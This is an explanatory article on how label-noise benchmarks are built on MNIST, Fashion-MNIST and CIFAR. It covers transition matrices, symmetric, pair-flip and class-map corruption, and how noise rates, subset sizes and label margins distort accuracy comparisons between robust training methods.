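# Label-noise benchmarks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and small image subsets: how they are built and how accuracy comparisons across noise rates go wrong

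## The basic experiment and its image sets

Label noise is the presence of wrong class labels in a dataset, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" or a handwritten 7 labelled as a 1. Image classifiers learn from labelled examples, and people who need many labels often get them cheaply from untrained crowd workers or from the search keywords that returned the images. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods meant to tolerate such errors. To test a method, they usually take an image set with good labels, corrupt a chosen share of the training labels, train on the result, and measure accuracy on test images with their original labels.

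### One experiment from start to finish

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, ran this test on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They left the images unchanged and changed training labels at random, but only between digits that look alike. They relabeled 2s as 7s, 3s as 8s, 7s as 1s, 5s as 6s, and 6s as 5s, each with probability N.

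They held out 10% of the training images as a validation split, to monitor training, and trained a small neural network with two hidden layers on the rest for 40 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The baseline used ordinary cross-entropy loss, which penalises the network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the supplied label. They then trained the same network with several noise-tolerant losses, including their own "forward correction", which makes use of the flip probabilities. Every network faced the standard MNIST test set with its clean labels. Because the corruption and the starting weights are both random, they ran everything five times. Average test accuracy, in per cent:

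| Training loss | No added noise | N = 0.2 | N = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (baseline) | 97.9 | 97.5 | 53.0 |
| Forward correction, true flip probabilities | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| Forward correction, estimated flip probabilities | 97.9 | 97.7 | 64.9 |

At N = 0.2 the methods score almost the same. At N = 0.6 the baseline's accuracy falls sharply, to 53%. The noise affects five of the ten digits, so only about 30% of all training labels are wrong, but for those five digits the wrong label is more common than the right one. A network that learned the most frequent label for each digit would get the five unaffected digits right and the other five wrong, scoring about 50%. The baseline's score is close to that, so it learned the corrupted labels rather well.

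For the 97.3% in the second row, the experimenters gave the method the true flip probabilities, which nobody has outside an experiment. When the method had to estimate them from the noisy data, it lost most of its advantage.

Experimenters add errors to clean datasets because naturally noisy ones are harder to study. Clothing1M, for example, contains a million pictures from shopping websites, and *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) puts its noise rate at roughly 38.5%. Experimenters cannot vary that rate, they have no complete list of the wrong labels, and someone has to pay for a separate set of clean labels to test on. When they corrupt a clean dataset, they keep the original labels and can check, for instance, how many of the examples a method discarded were mislabelled. They can also raise the noise rate from zero while keeping the images, network and training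 schedule fixed, so a fall in accuracy beyond the run-to-run variation must come from the labels. The drawback is that artificial errors may not resemble the ones people make.

### The image sets

Three sets will come up again and again.

| Set | Contents | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, greyscale | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
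| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, 28×28 pixels, greyscale | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

MNIST combines two collections of handwritten digits from the US standards agency NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges say that no writer appears in both the training and test sets. They also say that the first 5,000 test images are "cleaner and easier than the last 5000", so testing on only the first thousand probably overstates accuracy. Some researchers consider even the full test set small. *Cold Case* (2019) describes the reconstruction of 50,000 more test digits that had been lost.

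Networks have long exceeded 99.7% accuracy on MNIST, which leaves little room for a method to stand out unless the noise is heavy. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a harder replacement in the same format, built from the online retailer Zalando's product pictures. Its classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots, and several are easy to confuse at 28 by 28 pixels. A support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) with identical settings scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. CIFAR-10 is harder still. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) lists an early convolutional network with 18% test error, or 11% when training included randomly altered copies of the images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 1,000 test images each.

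Researchers still use these old image sets. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise and describes the procedure as standard practice.

Many studies use only a few thousand images from a set, or fewer, mainly to save computing time. Comparing five methods at five noise rates with five seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices) takes 125 training runs, before any tuning. Patrini and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiments five times but ran the CIFAR ones once, because the deeper networks took too long to train. Small sets also suit teaching and quick trials. University courses hand out reduced versions for assignments, and Xiao and colleagues attribute MNIST's popularity to its size, which lets people test an idea quickly. *Towards End-to-End Automation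 of AI Research* (2026) includes a label-noise study on all three sets that an AI system ran and wrote up. A commenter on the manuscript corrected the study's noise-free accuracy from 85% to 75%.

### The transition matrix

A transition matrix, T, is a compact recipe for the corruption. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an image of true class i carries the label j. Take three Fashion-MNIST classes and some invented numbers:

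| True class | Labelled shirt | Labelled coat | Labelled bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Coat | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Bag | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

To corrupt a dataset, the experimenter first fixes the transition matrix, then draws a new label for each image using the probabilities in the row for its true class. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) follows the same order. With 1,000 images in each of the three classes, the expected counts are 300 shirts labelled as coats, 200 coats labelled as shirts and 100 bags labelled as one or the other. That makes 600 wrong labels out of 3,000, a noise rate of 20%.

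Each row must sum to one because every image gets some label, but the columns need not. Here 1,150 images end up with the label "coat" and only 800 of them are coats, so a coat label is right about 70% of the time, even though coats keep their labels 80% of the time. These two rates are easy to confuse, especially because some formulas index the noisy label first, including one in Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*.

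With a single matrix, every shirt is also equally likely to be mislabeled as a coat, whatever it looks like. In some other kinds of corruption, that probability depends on the image.

### Pattern first, errors later

Modern interest in label noise owes a lot to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. A standard convolutional network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes gives. No pattern linked the images to their labels, so the network must have stored the examples individually, which the field calls memorisation. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, their networks again fitted the whole training set perfectly, and test error climbed towards 90% as the corrupted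 share grew.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) put random labels on 20% to 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fit the noise.

Simple arithmetic suggests why a network learns the correct digits before it memorizes the wrong labels. If 40% of 6,000 images of the digit 3 are given wrong labels, spread evenly over the other nine digits, 3,600 images keep the label 3 and each wrong label gets about 267. The images share the same strokes, so early updates affect the network's output for all of them, and push it towards "3" more than thirteen times as strongly as towards any other digit. This continues until the network gives a typical 3 a probability of about 0.6 for "3" and 0.04 for each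 alternative, when the effects of the updates through the shared strokes cancel out. The network's top answer is still correct, so test accuracy is high, but the training loss is far from zero. The network can lower it further only by telling individual images apart by their accidental details, and a large network has enough parameters to do so.

A baseline's score therefore depends on how long it trains. With 20% symmetric noise on MNIST (a wrong label is equally likely to be any other digit), Patrini and colleagues measured 96.9% accuracy for cross-entropy after 40 epochs. Under the same noise, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, measured 94.05% for standard training, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. They used a nine-layer convolutional network, which normally beats a small fully connected one on clean digits. Their score was probably lower because the network trained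 for longer and had more capacity to memorise wrong labels, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) qualifies the early findings by pointing out that the random-label experiments left out data augmentation, the routine cropping, flipping and recolouring of training images at random. Augmentation does not eliminate the problem. Song and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, with 40% symmetric noise and the usual regularisation, including augmentation, and the results were still clearly worse than with clean labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had memorised the same random labels still disagreed substantially on unseen images. If that also holds for partly corrupted sets, some of the test errors caused by label noise are specific to each run, and a single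 run is a poor guide to them.

### The methods under test

Backward correction, one of two methods from Patrini and colleagues, multiplies the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T. Averaged over the noise, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. But inverting T can be numerically unstable, and in their experiments backward correction usually did worse than the other method.

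Forward correction keeps the loss function unchanged but multiplies the network's class probabilities by T, so that the loss compares the noisy label with a prediction of noisy labels. If the network is certain that a picture shows a shirt, the matrix above converts this prediction to probabilities of 0.70 for the label "shirt" and 0.30 for "coat". The loss for a coat label is then −ln 0.30, about 1.2, whereas plain cross-entropy would give an enormous loss.

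The guarantee behind forward correction effectively assumes unlimited data. Zhang and Sabuncu object that a network able to memorise its training set can defeat the correction. So long as correct labels dominate in T, they argue, the corrected loss on each training image is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the noisy label, as it is without correction. The example meets this condition, since the largest entry in the "coat" column is for true coats. The 97.3% at N = 0.6 does not count against the objection, because the wrong labels were in the majority there. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* also examines why correction performs disappointingly even under ideal conditions.

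Importance reweighting multiplies each example's loss by the probability of its label given the image in clean data, divided by the same probability in noisy data. For an unmistakable shirt, the label "coat" gets weight 0 and the label "shirt" gets 1/0.70, about 1.4. Liu and Tao (2014) worked this out for two classes in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, and *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* (2021) applies it to several classes with a known T.

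Robust losses need no matrix, because they limit how much a single implausible label can influence training. Mean absolute error does this, and in theory its best solution is the same with symmetric noise as without it, up to very high noise rates. But it trains badly. On clean CIFAR-100 it peaked at 38.29% over 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise between the two is the loss (1 − f^q)/q, where f is the probability the network gives to the supplied label. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals mean absolute error, up to a constant factor, at q = 1. With q = 0.7, an example whose label has probability 0.01 has about 4% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, and one whose label has probability 0.9 has 93%. Researchers still propose new losses of this family, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions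 for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) includes Zhang and Sabuncu's loss among its baselines.

Low-loss selection relies directly on the fact that networks learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a high loss is a sign that an example's label contradicts the common pattern, so the method drops that example before the network can memorise it. In Co-teaching, the version from Han and colleagues, two networks each pick their low-loss examples and pass them to the other. Over the first ten epochs, the share of discarded examples rises to the noise rate, which the experimenters supply.

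On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching reached 91.32% accuracy, compared with 66.05% for standard training. With 20% symmetric noise, Co-teaching scored 97.25% and forward correction with an estimated transition matrix scored 98.80%. With 45% pair-flip noise, which gives all mislabeled images of a digit the same wrong label, Co-teaching scored 87.63% and forward correction fell to 0.24%. Random guessing would have scored about 10%, so the estimated matrix probably paired nearly every digit with the wrong one.

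## How clean labels are corrupted

Most studies take their transition matrix from a few standard patterns. Implementations of the same named pattern differ, so two studies that both report 40% noise on the same images may train on very different numbers of wrong labels.

### Symmetric noise and pair flip

Symmetric noise makes all mistakes equally likely. With K classes and a noise rate r, a label survives with probability 1 − r and turns into each of the other K − 1 classes with probability r/(K − 1). To apply it, the experimenter goes through the training images one at a time and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below r, one of the wrong classes, picked at random, replaces the clean label. For four classes and r = 0.3 the transition matrix is:

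| True class | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

On Fashion-MNIST, which has 6,000 training images per class, a noise rate of r = 0.2 leaves about 4,800 coats labeled "coat" and relabels about 133 as each of the nine other classes.

Pair flip sends all of a class's errors to one other class, usually the next in the numbering, and the last class loses its labels to the first:

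| True class | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Han and colleagues describe pair flip as a simulation of labellers who confuse only very similar classes. But it changes each corrupted label to the next class number, which does not pair similar classes on these image sets. On MNIST, 0s become 1s and 1s become 2s. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, so cats become deer, frogs become horses and trucks become airplanes. Pair flip reproduces one feature of human error, that a class's mistakes are concentrated in one other class, but not the resemblance that causes it.

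*Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021) puts the upper limit on the noise rate at (K − 1)/K for symmetric noise with K classes and at 0.5 for pair flip. With ten classes and 90% symmetric noise, an image of a 3 is equally likely to carry any of the ten labels, so the labels hold no information about the images. At 50% pair flip, the right label and one wrong label are equally common.

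### The three class maps

For other asymmetric noise the experimenter needs a class map, a list of which classes lose labels to which. These are the usual ones for the three image sets:

| Image set | Class map | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2→7, 3→8, 7→1, 5↔6 | Patrini and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | truck→automobile, bird→airplane, deer→horse, cat↔dog | Patrini and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST | ankle boot→sneaker, sneaker→sandal, pullover→shirt, coat↔dress | Zhang and Sabuncu |

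Each map changes labels in five of the ten classes, with probability N as in the MNIST experiment above. In the transition matrix, the rows for the other five classes have a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The papers confirm these attributions. Patrini and colleagues give both the digit map and the CIFAR-10 map, and say they wanted to mimic real mistakes between similar classes. Zhang and Sabuncu credit them for the CIFAR-10 map and built the Fashion-MNIST map themselves. They linked classes that were close together in a t-SNE plot, which places images on a plane so that similar ones tend to be near each other. This may be why the map swaps coat and dress labels, although a person would probably be more likely to mistake a coat for a pullover.

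The maps have changed in copying. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semi-Supervised Two-Stage Approach to Learning from Noisy Labels*, say that they follow the set-up of Patrini and colleagues, but they list 5→6 in one direction only, which, taken literally, leaves four affected digits. Their text gives the CIFAR-10 map correctly, but the matrix they print as a CIFAR-10 example appears to be the one for digits. Applied to CIFAR-10, it would relabel birds as horses (2→7), cats as ships (3→8) and horses as automobiles (7→1), and swap dogs and frogs (5↔6). The matrix may just be the wrong illustration, and since it includes both directions between 5 and 6, the one-way arrow is probably a slip too. Even so, anyone who rebuilt the CIFAR-10 noise from the matrix would flip different labels from those described in the text.

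CIFAR-100 has a similar ambiguity. Patrini and colleagues used its 20 groups of five related classes and moved labels from each class to the next one in its group, with the last class going to the first. Zhang and Sabuncu write that they flipped each class "into the next circularly" and do not mention groups. A mislabeled beaver becomes a dolphin if "next" means the next class in its group, but a bed if it means the next class in the alphabetical list of all 100.

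Code can also go wrong with a correct map. The digit map contains a chain, 2→7→1, and the Fashion-MNIST map has another, from boots through sneakers to sandals. A program must therefore look up each image's clean label and change it at most once. If it instead applies the arrows one after another to the same list of labels, with N = 0.4, it turns 40% of the 2s into 7s, then turns 40% of everything now labelled 7 into 1s. Of the original 2s, 24% end up as 7s and 16% as 1s. The same method also gives the wrong noise rate when two classes exchange labels. If the program changes 5s to 6s and then 6s to 5s, some of the original 5s return to their correct label, and only 24% of them stay wrong.

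The CIFAR-10 map is still in use in 2026, though authors tend to describe it loosely. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* illustrates its 40% asymmetric noise with horse↔deer and dog↔cat, but the original map does not include horse→deer. The paper's scores for five existing methods are identical to the peak scores in *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020), which gives deer→horse as its example, so at least those five scores probably come from the usual one-way map. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* shows a picture of its "predefined class-transition matrix" for CIFAR-10. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes asymmetric noise that moves labels to a similar class. None of these three recent papers uses MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, so they don't show whether the maps for those datasets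 are still in use.

### Noise that depends on the image

Instance-dependent noise gives each image its own flip probabilities, so an ambiguous 7 can be more likely to be mislabeled than a neat one. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* uses this definition, following *Part-dependent Label Noise* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and other papers.

To create such noise, the experimenter needs a rule for computing flip probabilities from an image. For example, they could train a classifier on the clean labels and replace an image's label with the classifier's second most probable class, more often when the classifier is less confident. The overall noise rate is the average of the images' flip probabilities, so the experimenter can scale these probabilities to reach a target rate.

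*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* approximates image-dependent noise with less work. It divides the CIFAR images into 50 groups and gives each group a random transition matrix, in which the correct label stays more likely than any single wrong one. The noise depends on the image only if images in the same group look alike, and the description omits how the groups are formed. Suppose that group membership is random, and that cats are mislabeled as dogs 10% of the time in half of the groups and 40% of the time in the rest. Nothing in a picture of a cat shows which group it belongs to, so for a network the noise is the same as if every cat had a 25% chance of being mislabeled as a dog, which is ordinary class-level noise with an averaged matrix.

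### Which labels can replace the true one

The definition of symmetric noise above excludes the clean label from the draw. Patrini and colleagues do the same, spreading the flips over "all the other classes". Others select a share r of the images and draw each new label from all K classes, so about one in K of those images keeps its clean label. *DivideMix* does this for its main results and notes that other studies exclude the true label. *SemiNLL* (2020), whose tests include MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, also changes labels to "all possible labels".

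Under the all-classes rule, a label stays correct with probability 1 − r + r/K, and the actual share of wrong labels is r(K − 1)/K. The fewer the classes, the larger the gap, so it matters most for experimenters who keep only a few classes of an image set:

| Nominal rate | Wrong labels, K = 3 | Wrong labels, K = 10 | Wrong labels, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.3% | 18% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 45% | 49.5% |
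| 80% | 53.3% | 72% | 79.2% |
| 90% | 60% | 81% | 89.1% |

A paper's wording does not always show which rule its code used. Zhang and Sabuncu divide the noise rate among K − 1 classes in their theory, but in their experiments they map a true label "to a random label through uniform sampling", which fits either rule. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* says that labels flip to any of the other classes, yet it reports 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90% symmetric noise. If flips had excluded the clean label, all ten labels would have been equally likely for every image and no method could have beaten guessing. The experiment must have used the all-classes rule, under which 19% of labels are right and each wrong class gets 9%.

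Readers can also infer the rule from published counts. In a random sample of 5,000 CIFAR-10 training labels, Li and colleagues found 20.3% wrong at a nominal 20%, and 58.4% wrong at a nominal 60%. The all-classes rule predicts 18% and 54%. Sampling error at that size has a standard deviation of at most about 0.7 percentage points, so the wrong-classes-only rule fits much better.

The choice of rule affects some methods far more than others. In *DivideMix*, the cross-entropy baseline on CIFAR-10 averaged 57.9% over its last ten epochs at a nominal 50% noise rate, where about 45% of labels were actually wrong, and 26.1% at a nominal 80%, where about 72% were wrong. Linear interpolation between those points puts the baseline at about 52% when half of the labels are actually wrong, six points lower than at a nominal 50%. The DivideMix method fell only from 94.4% to 92.9% between the same two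 noise rates, so the same adjustment lowers its accuracy by about 0.3 points. An experimenter who runs the baseline with the clean label excluded, but copies a robust method's score from a paper that allows it, will exaggerate the method's advantage by several points.

### Exact counts, independent flips and new draws

A noise rate of 40% can mean that each label flips independently with probability 0.4, as when experimenters draw from a transition matrix, or that exactly 40% of the images get new labels. *DivideMix* describes replacing labels "for a percentage of the training data", which suggests the second meaning. Even then, the number of wrong labels varies a little because some of the chosen images get their original label again.

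When each label is flipped independently with probability r, the fraction of wrong labels varies from draw to draw. This variation hardly matters on a full image set. With 50,000 images and r = 0.4, the standard deviation of the number of wrong labels is √(50,000 × 0.4 × 0.6), about 110 labels, or 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 images it is 15.5 labels, or 1.5 points, and the actual noise rate falls outside the range from 37% to 43% in about one draw in twenty.

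The variation is larger within a class. When an experimenter applies pair flip at 45% to a subset of 1,000 images, with 100 from each of ten classes, the number of flipped labels in a class has a standard deviation of about five, and each class has about an 18% chance that at least half of its labels flip. On average this happens to nearly two of the ten classes, although the nominal rate is below the 50% limit. Flipping exactly 450 labels in the whole subset barely helps, because the flips can still fall unevenly across the classes. To prevent this, the experimenter has to flip exactly 45 labels in each class.

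Experimenters who repeat a run must also decide whether to draw new noise each time. Zhang and Sabuncu generated new noisy labels for each of their five runs, and Patrini and colleagues apparently did the same on MNIST. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* averages over "three random trials", which may or may not mean that the labels changed. If the labels stay fixed, the spread of the scores doesn't include the variation between noise draws. Either way, all methods in a given run should train on the same noisy labels, because otherwise one may get an easier draw.

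Labels should be corrupted once, before training starts. If the code that loads each batch also corrupts the labels, every image gets a newly drawn label in every epoch. After 200 epochs at 40% symmetric noise, a typical image has carried its correct label about 120 times and each wrong one about nine times, so the network has no fixed error to memorise. An experiment in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* suggests how much repeated labels help. As the number of noisy labels per CIFAR-10 image rose from one to ten, the accuracy of forward correction with the true transition matrix improved steadily and approached that of training on only the correctly labelled images.

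### Per-class and overall rates

Symmetric noise and pair flip change the same share of labels in every class, so each class's noise rate equals the overall rate, but the two differ with the three class maps. The overall rate is the average of each class's probability of losing its label, 1 − T_ii, weighted by the class's share of the training images.

On MNIST with N = 0.4, only the labels of the digits 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 are corrupted. These digits have 5,958, 6,131, 5,421, 5,918 and 6,265 training images, 29,693 in total. The expected number of wrong labels is therefore 0.4 × 29,693, or about 11,900 out of 60,000. This is 19.8% of the training set, about half the nominal 40%. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes are equal in size, the figure is exactly 20%.

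| Corruption at a nominal 40% | Labels actually wrong |
|---|---|
| Symmetric, ten classes, clean label excluded | 40% |
| Symmetric, ten classes, clean label allowed | 36% |
| Pair flip | 40% |
| MNIST digit map | 19.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 map | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, each class to the next in its group | 40% |

Patrini and colleagues warn in a caption that the meaning of N depends on the type of noise and the number of classes. *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels*, which uses only symmetric noise and pair flip, defines the noise rate as the share of all training labels that are corrupted. A reader who applies that definition to a class map will expect twice as many corrupted labels as there are.

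Treating the noise setting as the fraction of wrong labels can reverse a conclusion. In Zhang and Sabuncu's Fashion-MNIST experiments, the cross-entropy baseline scored 93.24% with uniform noise at 0.2 and 89.82% with asymmetric noise from their class map at 0.4. About 20% of the labels were wrong in each case, so the asymmetric noise lowered accuracy more for a similar number of wrong labels. Comparing both types at 0.2 makes asymmetric noise look slightly milder, with a score of 93.72%, because the class map at that setting corrupts only about 10% of the labels. Their CIFAR-10 results reverse in the same way, with 86.98% for uniform noise at 0.2, 88.59% for the class map at 0.2 and 80.11% for the class map at 0.4. If their uniform draw could return the clean label, the uniform runs had 18% wrong labels, which is still much closer to 20% than to 10%.

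An experimenter also cannot double N to match a symmetric rate of 40%, because above N = 0.5 most labels in the affected classes are wrong. *DivideMix* uses N = 0.4 because some classes become indistinguishable above 0.5. With N below 0.5, the three maps corrupt less than about 25% of all labels.

The maps also upset the balance between classes. CIFAR-10 starts with 5,000 training images in each class. At N = 0.4, about 7,000 images carry the label "automobile" and 3,000 the label "truck". The counts for "airplane" and "horse" rise in the same way, while those for "bird" and "deer" fall. Symmetric noise and pair flip leave the expected counts equal. A method that rebalances the classes during training may therefore improve accuracy under the class map for reasons that have little to do with tolerating wrong labels. Ding and colleagues report "surprisingly large gains" from oversampling the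 rarer classes in their experiments.

In a small subset, the overall noise rate also depends on which classes the experimenter keeps. With only the digits 0 to 4, the map's two remaining flips, 2→7 and 3→8, lead to labels outside the subset. With only the digits 5, 6 and 7, the flip 7→1 also leads outside the subset, but 5 and 6 can still be swapped, and they make up about two thirds of the images.

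### What a paper must state

The surest way to make noisy labels reproducible is to publish them. A file with one byte per label takes 60 kilobytes for all of MNIST. Failing that, readers need the following details to build equivalent noise, and the original code and seeds to recover the same labels:

- the image set, the classes and the exact images used, with the numbering of the classes if the noise depends on it;
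- the full transition matrix, or every arrow of the class map with its direction;
- for instance-dependent noise, the rule that gives each image its probabilities, including any groups or auxiliary classifier;
- whether the rate applies to each affected class or to the whole training set, and the number of labels that ended up wrong;
- for symmetric noise, whether the draw can return the clean label;
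- whether each label flips independently or the number of flips is exact, and if exact, whether per class or overall;
- the order of taking the subset, splitting off validation images and corrupting labels, and whether the validation labels are noisy too;
- the number of noise draws, which runs share a draw, and whether all methods train on the same noisy labels;
- the seed for each draw, together with the code and the version of the random-number library, since the seed alone does not fix the labels.

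## What a noise rate says about difficulty

Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ greatly in difficulty, and a dataset with fewer wrong labels can be harder to learn from than one with more. In the MNIST experiments of Han and colleagues, standard training reached 66.05% accuracy with 50% symmetric noise but only 56.52% with 45% pair flip. At 45% pair flip, a single wrong label is nearly as common in each class as the right one.

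### The margin

For a given true class, let p be the probability of the correct label and q the probability of the most common wrong label. The margin p − q is positive when the correct label is the most common one among images of that class, and negative when a wrong label is.

With symmetric noise at rate r and K classes, p = 1 − r and q = r/(K − 1), so the margin is 1 − rK/(K − 1). It reaches zero at the upper limit given earlier, r = (K − 1)/K, which is 0.9 for ten classes, 0.67 for three and 0.5 for two. With pair flip, p = 1 − r and q = r for any number of classes, so the margin is 1 − 2r and reaches zero at r = 0.5.

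The two-class case goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988), whose *Learning From Noisy Examples* compares a correct classification rule with one that is wrong on a fraction ε of examples, when each label flips with probability η. The correct rule disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η, and the incorrect rule at η + ε(1 − 2η). The gap is ε times the margin, 1 − 2η. At η = 0.2, a rule with 10% errors disagrees with 26% of the labels, against 20% for the correct rule. At η = 0.45, it disagrees with 46%, against 45% for the correct rule, and a learner needs far more examples to detect the difference.

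The last column of this table, explained below, is a rough count of the labels needed to tell the correct label from the main wrong one.

| Corruption | p | q | Margin | (p + q)/(p − q)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% symmetric, ten classes | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 60% symmetric, three classes | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 70 |
| 45% pair flip | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 40% asymmetric (class map), affected classes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 |
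| 90% symmetric, ten classes, drawn from all labels | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 28 |
| 90% symmetric, ten classes, drawn from wrong labels only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | no number is enough |

The first two rows have the same noise rate, but with three classes the errors are split between only two wrong labels, and the margin falls from 0.33 to 0.10. Keeping only three classes to save time therefore makes the task much harder, unless the code can also draw the clean label. If it can, p is 0.60, q is 0.20, and the count drops from 70 to 5.

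The same choice determines whether a model can learn at all from ten classes with "90% noise", as the last two rows show. When the clean label can be drawn, the margin is 1 − r for any number of classes. For a class map, the margin differs between classes. At N = 0.4, it is 0.20 for the five affected classes and 1 for the others.

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, trained convolutional networks at many noise rates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet set. When all the mislabeled examples in a class received the same wrong label, accuracy held up until the noise rate approached 50%, and beyond that the networks learned the wrong label instead of the right one. With uniform noise, accuracy fell noticeably only near 90%. Drory and colleagues drew replacement labels from all the classes, including the correct one, so even at that rate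 the correct label was slightly more common than any other.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose n training images of the same class look alike to a network. On average, the correct label leads the main wrong one by n(p − q) images. The standard deviation of that lead is about √(n(p + q)) when the margin is small. The average lead equals one standard deviation when n = (p + q)/(p − q)², the count in the table. With that many images, the wrong label outnumbers the correct one about one time in six. With four times as many, this happens about 2% of the time.

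*Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries* (Shah, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) studies a procedure that looks at labels one by one and stops when it can identify the most common label with a risk of error below δ. A step in the proof shows that the procedure needs at least (p + q)/(p − q)² × ln(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average. For a 5% risk the logarithm is about 2.1, so 45% pair flip takes at least 210 labels on average. The paper's own algorithm has a guarantee that depends on the margin in nearly the same way, but with a much larger constant.

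The margin affects the count most because the formula squares it, but three rows of the table have the same margin, 0.10, and counts of 28, 70 and 100. The count is lowest where few images carry either of the two labels, since the lead then varies less by chance. It is somewhat too low there, because the formula considers only one wrong label and any of the nine could outnumber the correct one by chance.

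Equal increases in the noise rate also raise difficulty by different amounts. Going from 40% to 45% pair flip raises the count from 25 to 100, while the same increase in ten-class symmetric noise raises it from 2.1 to 2.4. Averaging accuracies over several noise rates therefore combines tests of very different difficulty.

### Why small subsets suffer most

The count is an absolute number of images, so it doesn't shrink with the dataset. On full MNIST, which has about 6,000 images per digit, a count of 100 is easy to meet. In a subset with 100 images per digit, meeting it uses every image in the class.

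A network also has to learn more than one pattern per class. For example, people write 7s with and without a crossbar. Drory and colleagues found that a network tends to give a test image the most common label among the training images most similar to it, much as a k-nearest-neighbour classifier does. The relevant number is therefore the size of a group of similar images, which may be a small fraction of the class.

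They give an exact formula for the probability that the correct label wins such a vote. Applied to groups of three sizes, and counting a tie as a failure, it gives:

| Corruption | 10 similar images | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% symmetric, ten classes | 77% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 40% asymmetric, affected classes | 63% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 45% pair flip | 50% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 60% symmetric, three classes | 43% | 80% | over 99.9% |

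With 1,000 similar images, the four settings are practically the same. With ten, they range from 43% to 77%, and their order has little to do with the noise rate. Readers of a full-dataset study in which networks tolerate 45% pair flip should not expect the same from a subset of 1,000 images.

Voting among a few neighbours may also explain the scores from Han and colleagues at the start of this section. After 200 epochs their standard network had probably memorised many wrong labels, so only a few neighbours would influence each prediction. If three neighbours vote and ties are broken at random, the prediction is right 57% of the time under 45% pair flip and 61% under 50% symmetric noise. The measured accuracies were 57% and 66%. Three is an arbitrary choice, but the calculation shows that voting helps much less when the margin is small.

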